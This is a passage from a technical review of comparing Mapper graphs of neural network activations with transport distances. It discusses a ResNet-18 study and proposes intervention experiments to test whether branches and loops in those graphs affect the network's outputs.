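which is the number of inputs that belong to only one of the two clusters. (The printed formula sums over every pair of inputs, which would make the cost depend only on the sizes of the clusters. The version here follows the accompanying text, which pairs each input with itself.) The squared distance is

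d² = min Σ c(y, y′)·ξ(y, y′), summed over all pairs of clusters

where ξ(y, y′) is the weight moved from y to y′. Each cluster has a fixed total weight, and its weight can be split between several partners, so the graphs need not have the same number of nodes.

For example, suppose one graph has the clusters {1, 2, 3} and {3, 4}, the other has {1, 2} and {2, 3, 4}, and every cluster has weight ½. If we match them in that order, the clusters in each pair differ by one input, so d² = (1 + 1)/2 = 1. If we match them the other way, the pairs differ by two and four inputs, which would give (2 + 4)/2 = 3.

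If the inputs differ, the program has to match them as well. It chooses weights π(x, x′) between inputs along with ξ and minimises

Σ (ω(x, y) − ω′(x′, y′))²·π(x, x′)·ξ(y, y′)

over both. This is the Gromov–Wasserstein distance. It is harder to compute because the search can stop at a solution that is only locally best. In a small example, the best of 20 runs gave a distance of 0.1079, and the second-best solution gave 0.1372 and matched one cluster with different partners, because two parts of the graph were nearly symmetrical. With new images, the two arms of a branch could easily be exchanged in the same way.

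### What the distance found in ResNet-18

Zhou and colleagues compared layers 4, 8, 12, 13, 14 and 15 of a ResNet-18 with layer 16, using the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They expected the distance to shrink toward the last layer as the network separated the classes. The distance generally did shrink for both random and foreground sampling when ω recorded membership as above.

They also tried two versions in which ω(x, y) measures the shortest route through the graph from a cluster that contains x to cluster y. With these, the distance rose sharply at layer 14. They argue that membership is the better choice because it determines how the graph connects. It does, but the route-based versions measure connections more directly, and they stated their preference after one version had agreed with the hypothesis. The rise at layer 14 needs an explanation before it can be dismissed.

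They also used the matching to transfer colours from single-class nodes in layer 15 to nodes in layer 16, and many of the colours agreed with the true labels. Some agreement is unavoidable because the program matches clusters that contain the same images, and an image's label is the same in both layers.

In another experiment, they built four increasingly coarse Mapper graphs of the Armadillo and the Stanford Bunny, two standard 3D models. The Armadillo's graphs shrank from 506 nodes to 23, and the distance from the finest graph grew at each step, so the distance reflects lost detail. But each 3D model's shape stayed the same, so a large distance between two activation graphs may come from a different cover rather than a different shape.

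A small distance doesn't guarantee that two graphs have the same branches either. Suppose an edge joins two clusters of 1,000 inputs each because they share a single input. Removing that input from one cluster deletes the edge and may break a loop, but that cluster still shares 999 of its 1,000 inputs with its match in the other graph. The distance can also be zero when both graphs contain the same artefact.

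The distance is most useful when compared with a baseline. An analyst could compute it between graphs of the same layer from 20 training runs, then check whether changing the data or training produces larger distances than retraining alone. Zhou and colleagues didn't do this, because their repeated runs restarted the matching program without retraining the network.

Other distances are sensitive to different things. *Mapper Comparison with Wasserstein Metrics* (2018) proposed an earlier transport distance to measure how stable Mapper is on a particular data set. *A Probabilistic Interpretation of the Ball Mapper Graph* (2026) uses transport to compare Ball Mapper graphs with different numbers of balls.

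*Towards an Optimal Bound for the Interleaving Distance on Mapper Graphs* (2025) instead computes an upper limit on the interleaving distance, which takes into account both the filter and the connections. Using this limit as the distance, giving each image of a simple shape the label of its nearest neighbour was 91.67% accurate. But with height as the filter, a horseshoe that opens downward was far from a similarly shaped sea snake that opens upward. For activation vectors sliced by norm, such a distance would count a branch that moved to higher norms as a change, even if the branch still separated the same inputs.

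### Changing activations along a branch or loop

A branch can pass every test so far and still not affect the network's outputs. To check whether it does, a researcher has to change the activations and run the remaining layers.

To test the leg–face branch, a researcher would start with images whose vectors lie near the fork, replace a vector in layer 4c with one farther along the leg arm, and record the scores for horses, dogs and other classes common on that arm. A matching change toward the face arm should favour different classes. Changing just one of layer 4c's 196 grid positions may have little effect, so the experiment should also change every position that shows the relevant body part.

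As a control, the researcher should also move the vector the same distance in random directions, which shows how much any disturbance affects the scores. A straight move can also change the norm, which is the filter. If the two arms are perpendicular rays, the midpoint between two vectors of length r, one on each arm, has a length of only 0.71r. Moving straight from legs to faces would therefore also weaken the response, so the researcher should run a second test that rotates the vector at constant length.

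Even a clear effect might show only that legs and faces lie in different directions, which an ordinary comparison of two averages could reveal. The researcher can test the branch by comparing two routes between the arms. One follows the average vectors of the nodes down one arm to the fork and up the other, while the second goes straight across the gap. If the fork is an intermediate state for the network, the route through it should produce scores like those for images that show both features, and the route across the gap should give less natural results.

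For the loop of dog and fox parts, the researcher could fit a closed curve through the average vectors of the six clusters and move an activation around it. The scores should change gradually. The order in which they change is informative, but their return to the starting values is guaranteed if the vector ends where it began. A shortcut across the middle of the loop should produce scores unlike those of its neighbours on the ring. The researcher could also collapse the loop to its centre and measure whether this harms the network's recognition of dogs more than an equally large change elsewhere.

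Researchers have made such interventions on the weekday circle, which they found without Mapper. No activation study described here moves a vector along a branch or around a loop from a Mapper graph and measures the output. Explainable Mapper instead produces its trajectories by changing the sentence and observing the vector.

Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson came closest to testing a structure that Mapper found when they fixed a network's first layer to an ideal circle of edge detectors. Their experiment concerned weights rather than activations, and it didn't test whether an ordinary network relies on the approximate circle it learns.

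Rathore and colleagues suggest a similar experiment for activations in language models, which they leave to future work. They would train BERT-like models with an added constraint that gives their Mapper graphs chosen structural properties. For example, the constraint might remove the branch between the time and place uses of "in". If the model then confused the two uses more often than a model trained with an equally strong but unrelated constraint, that would be evidence that the branch matters.
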